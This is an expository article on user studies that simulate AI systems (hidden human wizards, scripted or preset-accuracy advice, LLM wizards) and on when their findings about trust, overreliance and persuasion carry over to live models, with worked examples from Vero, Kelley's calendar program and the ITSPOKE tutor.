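# What user studies with simulated AI systems can show about deployed ones

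## How researchers simulate an AI system, and why

Many experiments on how people treat artificial intelligence (AI) use a simulated AI, which is a stand-in for a working system. Either a hidden person types the answers, or the researchers write the advice beforehand and decide which parts will be wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, have built simulated AIs for more than forty years. Some of the evidence on whether people trust machines, follow their advice or change their minds after talking to them comes from these experiments. The chatbots that people now use every day are live models, which produce their output on the spot in response to the user. Whether a finding from a simulated AI applies to a live model depends on how the AI was simulated and which of its properties the researchers fixed in advance.

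In *Vero*, Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues (2022) brought small teams together on Zoom and gave each team an "AI teammate" called Vero, an animated figure that floated, nodded and waved. A human confederate with a covered camera played Vero by switching between five animated backgrounds and speaking from a script. In an introductory video, participants heard that Vero was a classified project, which explained why they did not know of it, and that it had many voices and accents, which explained why it sounded like whichever of the 23 confederates was on duty. When a question fell outside the script, the confederate could reply that the answer was not in the database.

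Afterwards, 91.67 percent of the 168 participants believed Vero was a technology. About a quarter of the reasons they gave were its resemblance to a product they knew, such as Siri or Alexa. Others were its narrow knowledge and canned replies. The stiff script therefore helped the deception. But it also meant that the teams were interacting with a polite speaker that had a small set of sentences, which is very different from a current language model.

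### The listening typewriter and the calendar

Around 1980 John Gould and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether people could compose letters by dictating to a machine. No machine could yet recognise a large spoken vocabulary, so they simulated one. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) describes the set-up. Each participant spoke into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room typed the words, which appeared one by one on the participant's screen. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz published the work in 1983 as *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*.

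In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person, the wizard, does some or all of the work that participants attribute to a machine. Green and Wei-Haas trace the idea to 1975 at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers called it the "experimenter in the loop". Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, dates the name "Wizard of Oz" to around 1980, during doctoral work at the same university, and remembers a literal curtain between experimenter and participant.

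Kelley's thesis of 1983 and the article that followed it, *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* (1984), describe using a wizard to develop a program that would keep a person's appointments and accept ordinary typed English. At first Kelley did all the language processing by hand. Then 15 participants used a half-built program while Kelley stepped in wherever it failed, extending its dictionaries after each session. Finally, six new participants used the program without a wizard, and it handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts. This test of the real program on new people would have shown whether the simulation had misled Kelley. A study like Vero, which uses a wizard to learn about people and not to build anything, has no such test.

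In the listening typewriter studies, the human stand-in also shaped the results. People speak at 150 to 200 words a minute, but a good typist manages only 60 to 70, so Gould's participants had to dictate to a machine limited by its typist's speed. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987), in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, replaced the typist with a shorthand operator who could keep up with speech. The operator was far more accurate than any automatic recogniser they expected in the foreseeable future, and they planned to add errors to the text deliberately. *Listening typewriter simulation studies* (1990), a partial replication of Gould's experiment, also used machine shorthand and varied whether participants knew they were using a simulation.

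### Six ways to supply the output

Researchers have since added other ways to produce output that participants believe comes from an AI. The table orders these methods by how close the source of the output is to a working system.

| Design | What the participant sees | What the researcher controls | Fixed by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard | Replies to what the participant has just said or done | The wizard's script, training and permitted actions | Human speed, human understanding, human kinds of mistake |
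| Scripted output | The same text or advice, whatever the participant does | Every word | Nothing adapts to the participant |
| Advice with a preset accuracy | A verdict on each case | The share of wrong verdicts and the cases they fall on | The error rate and the pattern of errors |
| Replayed output | Real model output, recorded earlier | The model, the prompts and the choice of recordings | The same output for everyone; no follow-up |
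| Language model as wizard | Live replies, meant to represent some other system | The prompt, the settings and the role | The habits of the model used, which the imagined system may not share |
| Live model | Live replies from the system under study | The prompt, the version and the tasks | The version and settings; errors come as they come |

A wizard can answer anything, but only at the pace and in the manner of a person, so researchers limit how the wizard responds. Green and Wei-Haas put stock messages on function keys, partly so that the "system" would respond fast enough to be credible, and several of their student teams found that they needed two wizards to keep up. *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023), an anonymous workshop paper, raises two harder problems. Different wizards handle the same input differently, and it is unclear how a wizard can imitate a system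 whose behaviour nobody can predict before training it. The author leaves readers to work out how a model such as ChatGPT might fail.

The paper nonetheless concludes that the method is still valid if researchers give wizards written guides and practice sessions, and keep using the method as the product develops. The wizard would control everything at the start and only override an occasional bad output by the end. Guides and practice would make wizards more like one another but not more like a language model, because nobody can write a model's mistakes into a guide before seeing them. Only the gradual handover, which is roughly what Kelley did, addresses this problem, because the model itself produces more and more of the output.

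Scripted output avoids the wizard's variability by replacing the exchange with a fixed text. Every participant reads the same persuasive message or explanation, so a difference between two groups must come from either chance or whatever the researchers varied, such as a label that attributes the text to a person or to an AI.

Some researchers script only the AI's verdicts and set their accuracy in advance. Suppose that participants judge whether 20 hotel reviews are genuine, and a supposed AI advises them on each. The researchers decide that 16 verdicts will be right, then choose which four reviews will get wrong verdicts, called inserted errors, either at random or by design. A trained classifier would also misjudge some reviews, but not necessarily the same ones.

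To replay output, researchers run a real model on the reviews beforehand and show every participant the same recorded output. The errors are natural, made by the model in its own wording, but their frequency may still be artificial. If the model gets 19 of 20 reviews right and the researchers want each participant to see four errors, they have to keep collecting cases until they have four errors.

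The table's order does not reflect responsiveness. A wizard adapts to what the participant says, whereas a recording of even the best current model does not. A good wizard may therefore be the better substitute for a real system in an experiment on long conversations, while a recording may be better in an experiment on how people handle a classifier's mistakes.

### When a language model plays the wizard

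Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, as the wizard. They wanted users' reactions to a specialised chatbot, not yet built, that would persuade people to make environmentally friendly choices, such as switching to an electric car. They first generated 131 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4 played the persuader and another played a member of the public with an assigned age, income and political affiliation. They checked the transcripts for toxic, repetitive and unreadable messages and picked the settings that gave the best conversations. After that, 56 people who neither owned nor leased an electric car chatted with the model, which was called Jamie.

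Participants rated the quality of the conversation 4.42 out of 5 on average, but two experts who read a sample of the transcripts found Jamie "too salesman-like". They said Jamie would not settle for a smaller goal when someone clearly did not want to buy a car, and tended to assume that people could charge one at home overnight.

Fang and colleagues do not treat Jamie as a live model, although a working model wrote all of Jamie's messages during the session. They used their wizard to draw out reactions to an envisioned technology and did not offer it as that technology. Whether the model is a stand-in depends on the conclusion the researchers want to draw. If they conclude that GPT-4 with this prompt is pushy, they have observed the system they are describing. If they conclude something about the specialised chatbot, GPT-4 is a stand-in that may behave differently. The finished product may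 not be pushy, and it may have faults that Jamie lacked. By the same reasoning, an experiment with a live model becomes a simulation when somebody cites it as evidence about a different or later model.

In the 131 model-to-model conversations, GPT-4 also stood in for the participants. Simulating users is a separate practice from simulating an AI system, because it replaces the person in an experiment rather than the machine.

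### Which reasons for simulating still hold

In 1985, it was easy to argue that using a person to simulate a system saved money, because people understand natural language without any programming and the computers of the day did not. Green and Wei-Haas convinced reluctant computer science students with the example of a home banking program, whose users might enter a sum of money as "$4.00", as "300" or in words, spelled correctly or not. Hohenstein and colleagues still argued along these lines in 2022, saying that building an AI agent takes technical skills that many researchers of teamwork do not have. The argument is now weak for systems that work in text, because a language model can interpret misspelt sums of money, costs little to call and needs no rota of trained confederates. Fang and colleagues give lower cost and larger scale as their reasons for replacing the human wizard. The argument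 still applies to physical machines. Kelley recalls a supposedly driverless pizza truck with a human driver hidden in a box, and a hidden driver may still be cheaper than an autonomous truck.

Control, by contrast, has become a stronger reason to simulate as models have improved. An experiment on how people respond to wrong advice needs errors to study, and a good model makes few. At 80 percent accuracy, a participant who sees 20 cases encounters four errors on average. At 98 percent, if errors are independent, only about one participant in three sees any. Researchers must then recruit many more people, look for harder cases or insert the errors themselves. According to the workshop paper, a simulation also lets designers test an idea without the delays and technical faults of the underlying technology. Leaving these out helps when studying whether people would like the idea, but is a drawback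 when studying how they would get on with the product.

Safety is a good reason to simulate an AI system in some studies and a weak one in others. An ethics committee can read a script before any participant does, but it cannot review a live model's replies in advance. For this reason, Fang and colleagues ran their model-to-model conversations first, and found an average toxicity score of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is probably enough reassurance for a chat about electric cars, but advice on medicines would require more. Simulation also raises an ethical problem of its own, since it usually involves deceiving participants. Hohenstein and colleagues had to explain the deception to every team afterwards and let participants withdraw.

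The oldest reason to simulate a system is that it does not exist yet. Dictation software and machines that talk fluently about electric cars are now readily available, but researchers who want to know how people would treat an adviser that is never wrong still have to simulate one. For text-based systems, the expense of building a real one no longer justifies a simulation, so researchers who choose to simulate one today should be able to name the property they wanted to control.

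### What the studies measure

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice, and distinguished trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. After the 20 hotel reviews, for example, a participant might mark 5 out of 7 beside "I trust this system". Reliance is what the person does with the advice. Somebody may distrust a system and still rely on it because they have to use it.

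In 20 of the 22 studies surveyed, participants decide first, then see the advice, then decide again. For example, a participant might judge 20 reviews and get advice that is right on 16 and wrong on four. When the advice is right, the participant initially agrees with it in 11 cases and disagrees in five, then switches to the advice in four of those five. When the advice is wrong, the participant initially makes the same mistake in one case and disagrees in three, then switches in two of those three. The final answer matches the advice on 18 of the 20 reviews, so reliance, measured as agreement, is 90 percent. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, which this participant does in three of four cases. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, which happens in one of 16.

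Even so plain a notion as overreliance has more than one arithmetic. Raees and Papangelis define it in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix is narrower:

overreliance = (right first answers changed to wrong ones because of the advice) ÷ (all cases in which the first answer and the advice differed)

For the same participant, the formula gives two divided by eight, or 25 percent overreliance, while the definition gives 75 percent. The formula leaves out the review on which the person and the AI made the same mistake, and it includes in the denominator the disagreements in which the AI was right. Anyone comparing a figure from a simulated AI with one from a live model first has to check that both studies used the same fraction. Shared mistakes need particular attention because researchers who insert errors can make them as rare or as common as they like.

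Persuasion needs a different measure because opinions can't be marked right or wrong. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion or behaviour between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, usually in percentage points. If 48 percent of people who talked to a persuasive chatbot say their next car will be electric, against 40 percent of a control group who talked to it about something else, the effect is 8 points. All 56 participants in the experiment by Fang and colleagues talked to the persuader. Their ratings describe how they liked the conversation, and the persuasive effect can't be calculated without a control group.

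### How common simulation is

Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept 22 papers, most of them from 2023 to 2025. They classed 15 as using actual AI and seven as using simulated AI, meaning that no working system produced the advice.

That share describes one narrow kind of experiment. The review included only studies that measured by behaviour whether people relied on AI advice when they should and rejected it when they should not, which excludes experiments on persuasion and studies of teammates like Vero. "Actual" is also a broader label than "live", because the two-value coding does not separate models that ran during the session from those whose verdicts the researchers had stored beforehand. Most of the models that Raees and Papangelis list are older types of classifiers or statistical predictors, such as support vector machines and regressions, which return a verdict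 and hold no conversation. They note that the field has hardly begun to measure appropriate reliance on generative AI, whose answers are often not simply right or wrong. An experiment with a working model can also be unrealistic in other ways. Of the 22 studies, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, and 45 percent set them tasks unrelated to their expertise.

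## What has to match for a finding to carry over

External validity is the degree to which a causal finding holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. Almost any laboratory experiment raises doubts about people and settings. For example, when crowd workers judge cases they know nothing about, a reader may doubt that experts would behave the same way in their own workplace. Simulating the AI adds a doubt about the treatment, which is whatever the researchers give participants in order to observe its effect.

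Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, note that most experiments are local. Researchers study a convenient group of people, often in one place, with one version of a treatment, but their readers want to know about something more general. A treatment can also change while its name stays the same. Tennessee and California reduced class sizes statewide, partly because of research on the benefits. This required many new teachers and classrooms, which were scarce. Some of the new teachers may have been less qualified than those in the original experiment, and some classes were held in trailers and dilapidated buildings.

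The label "AI advice" similarly covers both hotel-review verdicts that researchers script and those that a trained classifier produces. The difference between scripted and generated output is larger in conversation. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) compares fixed texts with language-model dialogue and notes that fixed texts allow no clarification or reciprocal exchange. Someone who doubts a live chatbot, by contrast, can ask for evidence and get a new argument that nobody wrote in advance.

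Researchers can correct for some mismatches after an experiment is over. If too many participants were young and the effect differs by age, they can give the older participants more weight. But weighting can't correct for the difference between scripted and live advice if every participant received scripted advice. Researchers have to address that difference when they design the study, either by making the simulation resemble the deployed system or by testing several versions, including a live one.

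Shadish and colleagues separate external validity from construct validity, which concerns whether researchers have correctly named what they studied. In one of their examples, nurses gave future surgery patients a tour of the hospital and basic facts about surgery. If only the facts helped recovery, "patient education" would be too broad a name for the cause. Similarly, "AI teammate" may be too broad a name for Vero, but "scripted voice assistant" is probably narrow enough.

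The target also changes over time. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this a problem of temporal validity and argues that findings about fast-changing things can go out of date quickly enough to be a large source of error. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials that randomise people's access to AI, recommends pinning the model version so that an update doesn't alter the treatment halfway through. This protects the comparison within the study but doesn't show whether the finding holds for later versions. The paper advises treating a single study as informative about "a specific configuration" and not about AI in general.

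### Direction, ranking, size and rate

No simulation matches a live model in every respect, but many conclusions don't require a complete match. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) gives the example of participants who follow a tutorial to explore a dataset with a software toolkit. The artificial set-up limits conclusions about whether the toolkit is effective much more than conclusions about whether people can use it.

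Suppose researchers want to reduce overreliance and test a display that shows how confident the AI is in each verdict. They could draw any of the following conclusions, listed from the least demanding to the most.

| Claim | Example | What the simulation has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The display reduces overreliance | Whatever makes the display work, closely enough that the effect does not reverse |
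| Ranking | The display reduces overreliance more than a written explanation does | Anything that would help one design more than the other |
| Size | The display reduces overreliance by 10 percentage points | The strength of the treatment, and the mix of people and cases |
| Rate | Users of the finished product accept 30 percent of its wrong verdicts | Everything that affects the behaviour, including where the model errs |

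The direction of an effect can carry over from a crude simulation even if the effect is much weaker with a live model. But the direction can reverse if the simulation includes something the live system lacks. For example, researchers who script an AI's verdicts may also script its confidence figures, putting 60 percent beside the wrong verdicts and 95 percent beside the right ones. Participants would then learn to ignore the AI when the figure is low. If a live model shows 95 percent beside many of its wrong verdicts, people may accept more errors when they see the figures than when they don't. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* (Slough and Tyson, 2025) includes agreement in direction in its formal framework for accumulating evidence.

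A ranking also depends on a direction, that of the difference between two designs' effects. This direction is usually less likely to carry over than the direction of either effect, because two designs that both help may differ only a little. Suppose the display cuts overreliance by 10 points with scripted advice and the explanation cuts it by 7. If a live model's poor confidence figures reduce the display's benefit to 5 points and the explanation works as before, both designs still help, but the explanation now helps more.

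The size of an effect carries over only if the simulated treatment has the same average effect as the live one. Errors that shift both groups equally cancel out, because the effect is a difference between groups. Suppose participants in the laboratory accept 50 percent of wrong verdicts without the display and 40 percent with it, while users at work accept 30 percent and 20 percent. The display reduces acceptance by 10 percentage points in both settings, so the laboratory study gets the size of the effect right even though both of its acceptance rates are 20 points too high.

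Estimating the harm requires knowing both how often users accept wrong verdicts and how often the model gives them. If users accept 30 percent of wrong verdicts, an AI that errs on 20 cases in 100 leads to six accepted errors, and one that errs on two leads to 0.6. In a study with preset accuracy, the researchers choose the error rate, so the study cannot provide evidence about how often a deployed model is wrong.

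### When the error rate matches and the errors do not

A simulation can easily copy a model's error rate, but it is harder to copy which cases the model gets wrong, and in particular whether people get the same cases wrong. Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "genuine" and "fake", and a person working alone is right on 70 percent of cases while the AI is right on 80 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 percent of cases. If their errors are correlated, so that they fall on the same cases more often than chance, both might be wrong on, say, 15 percent.

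| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 65 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 15 |

When there are only two possible answers, a person and an AI that are both wrong have given the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens in 38 cases if their errors are independent and in 20 if their errors are correlated.

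Assume that the person keeps any answer that the AI agrees with and switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share *s* of disagreements, regardless of which of them is right. Final accuracy is then

0.8*s* + 0.7(1 − *s*)

with either pattern of errors. If *s* is one half, for example, it is 75 percent. A researcher who inserted errors at random would correctly predict the accuracy that people reach with a live model, despite having the pattern of errors wrong.

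But people often have some sense of when advice is wrong. Suppose that the person switches in 80 percent of disagreements when the AI is right and in only 30 percent when it is wrong. The number of correct final answers is now:

- independent errors: 56 + (0.8 × 24) + (0.7 × 14) = 85
- correlated errors: 65 + (0.8 × 15) + (0.7 × 5) = 80.5

The person and the AI together beat the AI alone by five points when their errors are independent, but by only half a point when their errors are correlated. A study that inserts errors at random would therefore greatly overstate the value of the partnership.

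The general formula explains the difference. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the person switches when the AI is right, *q* the share when the AI is wrong, and *x* the share of all cases on which both are wrong. Then

accuracy = 0.7 + 0.3*p* − 0.2*q* − *x*(*p* − *q*)

Each additional percentage point of shared errors lowers accuracy by *p* − *q* percentage points. For somebody who can't tell good advice from bad, *p* equals *q*, so accuracy doesn't change. The better people are at spotting bad advice, the more their accuracy falls when the AI's errors coincide with their own.

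The ranking of two interfaces can also reverse. Suppose the switching rates of 80 and 30 percent come from a cautious interface, and a more insistent one gets people to switch in 95 percent of disagreements when the AI is right and 60 percent when it is wrong. With independent errors, the cautious interface gives higher accuracy, at 85 percent against 84.4. With correlated errors, the insistent one does, at 81.25 percent against 80.5. The switching rates are the same in both cases, but with correlated errors there are fewer disagreements in which the AI is wrong, so users gain less from caution.

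Overreliance changes even more than accuracy. With the cautious interface and independent errors, the person ends up with the AI's wrong answer on the six shared errors and on 30 percent of the other 14, for a total of 10.2 out of 20 (51 percent). With correlated errors, the total rises to 16.5 out of 20 (82.5 percent). But by the narrower formula of Raees and Papangelis, which divides by all disagreements, overreliance falls from 11 percent to 7.5 percent, so two researchers with the same data could disagree about whether correlated errors make overreliance worse.

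Trust would probably develop differently too. If nobody tells people which answers were right, they can suspect an error mainly when the AI contradicts them. Of the AI's 20 errors in 100 cases, the person is right on 14 if the errors are independent and on only five if they are correlated. The two agree on 62 cases with independent errors and on 80 with correlated ones. Someone who judges an adviser by how often it agrees with them will prefer the AI with correlated errors, although it is no more accurate. Its agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because when the two agree they are right 81 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if their errors are independent.

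These figures assume that the switching rates stay the same when the pattern of errors changes, which may not be true. If people and the AI find the same cases hard, the five errors that remain may be blatant. But even if the person catches all five, accuracy rises only to 82 percent, three points below the figure for independent errors. The correlation between human and AI errors depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it.

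### One script cannot stand for a class

Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised how psychologists analysed experiments on language. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise his argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as participants do, and that an analysis has to allow for both. Suppose researchers compare how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If they treat the words as fixed, they assume that any repeat of the study would use the same 40 words. They may show that new readers would respond to those words in the same way, but not anything about nouns and verbs in general. To generalise to other nouns and verbs, they have to treat the words as random, meaning as a sample from all the words they might have used.

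Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with cat food. A manufacturer compares two recipes over 28 days, serving one in the morning and the other in the evening, and finds that the cats ate more of the second. The 56 measurements came from only seven cats, which makes them weaker evidence than they first appear. Similarly, an experiment in which 2,000 people read one persuasive message from an AI has a large sample of readers but a sample of only one message.

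Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing about Messages*, brought this criticism to research on communication. As Brashers and Jackson (1999), in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*, recount, they wanted researchers to use several messages of each kind and to treat the differences between messages as a source of random variation in the estimated effect. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that the true effects of comparable messages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that an experiment with 1,000 readers and 1,000 people in a control group has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. If all the readers see the same message, the standard error for messages of that kind is

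√(5² + 2.2²) ≈ 5.5 points

Recruiting ten times as many people lowers it only to about 5 points. Dividing the original 1,000 readers among 20 messages lowers it to √(5²/20 + 2.2²), or about 2.5 points.

Messages seem to vary widely relative to the differences that researchers look for. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices persuaders might face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The average differences were small, with a median correlation of about 0.10. The 95 percent prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new study is likely to fall, included both positive and negative values. So even the direction of an effect found with one pair of messages is a poor guide to its direction with another pair. Comparisons between a message and no message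 may be more consistent.

Using a single pair of scripts can also lead researchers to misidentify the cause. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, stress that failing to sample stimuli threatens construct validity as well as external validity. If the only friendly script is longer than the only unfriendly one, researchers can't tell whether people responded to friendliness or to length.

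Some researchers, including Morley, have defended single-message studies by arguing that a later meta-analysis, which pools results across studies, can provide the variety of messages. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* finds the multiple-message design more dependable, efficient and practical than this approach. Pooling can provide that variety if many teams write their own messages and otherwise run comparable studies, but not if they borrow one another's scripts.

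Findings from a study that uses a real model may still not carry over to the model's other outputs or to other models. According to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), it is a fallacy to treat a single output as representative of a prompt, because the model may produce something quite different next time. Replaying one recorded answer to every participant has this weakness. A live model writes new replies for each person, so a single experiment includes many of its outputs. They still come from one model, and usually from one prompt, so a conclusion about chatbots in general requires testing several models.

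### What repeated exposure adds

A one-hour session covers only the beginning of a person's experience with an AI, even if the study uses many scripts or several models. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that researchers can measure once people have had time to adapt. For example, 70 percent of doctors who have never had the AI's advice might get their hundredth case right.

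- The immediate effect is what happens when doctors see advice for the first time on that case. If 78 percent get it right, the effect is +8 points.
- The global effect compares doctors who have had advice on all 100 cases with doctors who have never had it. If 74 percent of the former are right, the effect is +4.
- The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and first-time users, here 74 − 78 = −4. Added to the immediate effect, it gives the global effect.
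- The skilling effect is what remains when doctors who had advice on the first 99 cases lose it on the last. If only 67 percent are right, the effect is −3, which suggests that their own skill has declined.

A study in which people judge 20 reviews in one sitting mostly measures the immediate effect. In this example, a hospital relying on such a study would expect twice the benefit it eventually gets. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

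Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a doctor sees the AI's advice. The unaided cases then come from doctors whose habits the advice has already shaped, so they poorly represent how doctors work without any AI. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased estimates if people gradually check the advice less, tire of alerts, or learn when to rely on it. They propose giving some decision-makers advice throughout the trial, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop receiving it at different times. Their analysis assumes that the algorithm recommends a single decision and stays the same during the trial, but they expect the same concepts to apply to generative models.

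Longer use would also reveal differences between a simulation and a live model that a short session hides. If a classifier keeps mistaking short reviews for fake ones, a regular user can learn to distrust it on short reviews. If researchers insert errors at random, participants can learn how often the advice is wrong, but not on which kinds of reviews. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early mistakes led people to rely too little on an algorithm later, so an error on the second review may affect the results more than one on the nineteenth. A script that passes for a machine for ten minutes will also repeat itself many times over a month, so participants may notice that it is scripted.

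### When the aim is to test a mechanism

Some researchers who simulate an AI would reply that they never meant to predict what users do. Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argued that psychologists often create an artificial situation because a theory predicts what should happen in it. The result tests the theory whether or not the situation occurs elsewhere. An artificial experiment can also show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. Calder, Phillips and Tybout's *Beyond External Validity* (1983) held that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when the purpose is to test theory. Shadish and colleagues, whose book is about generalising, accept the point. They mention the sleeper effect, in which a persuasive message changes attitudes only after a delay. It occurs under such limited conditions that it has little practical interest, but producing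 it showed that the theory behind it might be right.

This defence works well for a theory about, say, confident wording. Researchers could write a hesitant and a confident version of each wrong verdict, assign the versions to participants at random and count how many people accept each. If more people accept the confident versions across many verdicts, confident wording can increase overreliance. That result holds even though no live model would make exactly those mistakes. A live model might even be less suitable for this test, because its confident answers may also be longer or more often correct.

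The simulation does not have to look like a product either. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defence of laboratory research on aggression, argues that the meaning participants give to the situation matters more than its surface realism. Participants in the wording experiment have to take the verdicts seriously as advice, but a plain screen may be enough for that.

A simulation can't test a theory if it leaves out what the theory is about. If a theory holds that chatbots persuade people by answering their particular objections, an experiment with a fixed text can't test it, and if the text failed to persuade people, that would not count against the theory. A theory that people come to trust an AI because it agrees with them is easier to test with scripted verdicts, provided the researchers first find out which cases people get wrong. They can then have the AI make its errors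 on those cases for one group and on other cases for another.

Mook also noted that artificiality can strengthen a generalisation. If people follow wrong advice from a crude system, perhaps they would follow a fluent one even more readily. But this inference requires knowing in which direction the missing property would change the result, which is not always obvious. Vero's stiff manner helped convince people that it was a machine, so one can't assume that a more fluent Vero would have been more convincing.

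Readers can make a bad forecast from a sound test of a mechanism. Suppose that confident wording raised acceptance of wrong verdicts from 40 to 55 percent in the laboratory. The researchers can conclude that wording affects overreliance. But a company that multiplies those 15 percentage points by its number of users is assuming that the effect will be the same size in its product. To support that, it would need to test the wording on its own model's mistakes, with its own users, after they have had time to get used to it.

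## The same study run with a hidden person and with a machine

The most direct way to check a simulation is to run a study twice, once with a wizard and once with working software, and compare what the participants do. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh came close to this with ITSPOKE, a spoken tutoring program for basic physics. They first had a wizard do part of the program's work, later used software for that part, and kept the recordings from both versions.

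### A tutor with two kinds of listener

The tutoring program ITSPOKE put each question on a screen and read it aloud, and the student answered into a microphone. If the answer was wrong, the program went through the reasoning with the student before moving on. *Differences in User Responses to a Wizard-of-Oz versus Automated System* (Thomason and Litman, 2013) compared a version in which a wizard marked the answers right or wrong with one in which software transcribed and marked them. The rest of the tutor was the same in both versions, and nobody told the students about the wizard. Since the wizard never composed a sentence, this was a much smaller substitution than a confederate playing Vero.

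The software got about 19 percent of the words wrong and agreed with a human marker on 87 percent of the answers. In 72 percent of its marking mistakes it rejected a correct answer, so its students probably had more remedial exchanges. To keep this from distorting the results, Thomason and Litman compared the two versions one question at a time. The comparison covered 111 questions, with 1,542 answers from 21 students who used the wizarded tutor and 2,034 from 25 who used the automated one.

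The researchers calculated 79 features for each answer. Ten described the student's speech, including its loudness, pitch and duration. The other 69 gave the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns or tentative expressions like "maybe". At least one feature differed significantly between the two versions on 61 questions, which accounted for 67 percent of the answers.

Testing 79 features on every question will turn up some differences by chance. Thomason and Litman therefore shuffled the students into two new groups, each with the original mix of wizard and software users, and ignored any feature that also differed between the shuffled groups. They repeated this ten times. When they ignored every feature that differed in any of the ten shuffles, the questions that still showed a difference accounted for 58 percent of the answers.

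The shuffling removes features that vary so much from student to student that almost any way of dividing the students would show a gap. It is less effective at removing flukes. At the 5 percent significance level, a fluke in the real comparison has about one chance in 20 of recurring in a given shuffle, so it would remain after all ten shuffles about 60 percent of the time. A better benchmark would be the share of questions on which two shuffled groups differ, which Thomason and Litman do not report.

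The direction of the differences is more convincing than their number, because chance differences would have gone in both directions. Speaking time differed on 19 questions, and on 18 of them the students spoke for longer to the software. The share of pronouns differed on 10 questions, and it was higher with the wizard on all 10.

Students used fewer words with the automated tutor but took longer to say them. When asked how the directions of two forces compared, nine students told the version with a hidden person "they are opposite" and three said only "opposite". With the automated version, two said the full sentence and eight said only "opposite". Some students also spoke to the automated version slowly and loudly, pronouncing every syllable. One took almost four seconds to say "yes". People talk like this to a listener who keeps mishearing them, and Thomason and Litman suggest that the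 students had lost confidence in the tutor.

In a further test, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each of 97 questions to guess which version an answer came from. On 21 questions, it did significantly better than always guessing the more common version, when chance would produce about five such results.

### What the lack of random assignment leaves open

The students in this comparison came from two separate experiments. *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) dates the wizarded sessions to 2007 and the automated ones to 2008. The 2008 students may simply have been less talkative. The shuffling cannot reveal this, because each shuffled group contained the same mix of both years. The consistent direction of the difference does not rule it out either, since the same students answered many questions and a terse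 student is likely to be terse on most of them.

A difference between the two years' students would explain the short answers better than the slow, loud ones. Students have little reason to take four seconds to say "yes" unless they expect the tutor to misunderstand. Thomason and Litman also predicted that the gap would be small at the start of a session and grow as the software made mistakes. A difference in students would be unlikely to explain that growth, because naturally terse students would be terse from the start. They left testing this prediction for later work.

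The 2008 experiment also included a small wizarded group, and this time the researchers randomly assigned students to the wizard or the software. Drummond and Litman wanted to train software to detect when a student sounded uncertain, and they used the recordings to find out whether wizarded sessions would work as training data. They tested each detector on 53 students who had used the automated tutor, and scored it with a measure that combines missed and false detections.

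| Training recordings | Number of answers | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard, 2007 | 6,561 | 53.8 |
| Wizard, 2008 | 1,812 | 56.7 |
| Software, 2008 | 1,911 | 58.8 |
| Wizard, 2007 and 2008 | 8,373 | 63.5 |
| Wizard and software, 2008 | 3,723 | 68.4 |

Drummond and Litman concluded that recordings from the automated tutor train a detector better for automated use. A detector trained on the 1,911 automated answers did outperform one trained on the 6,561 wizarded answers from 2007, but much of that gap is unrelated to the wizard. Results from the two wizarded sets differ by 2.9 points, while those from the 2008 wizarded and automated sets differ by 2.1. The wizarded students of 2008 also all had the same version of the teaching strategy, whereas the automated students and the students in the test had a mixture. Drummond and Litman did no significance tests, so the 2.1-point difference may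 be noise.

The lower rows of the table suggest that wizarded recordings are useful but incomplete. The two wizarded sets together did better than the automated set alone, and the best score came from mixing wizarded and automated recordings from the same year. This supports the gradual handover that Kelley used for the calendar program.

### A teaching benefit that partly survived automation

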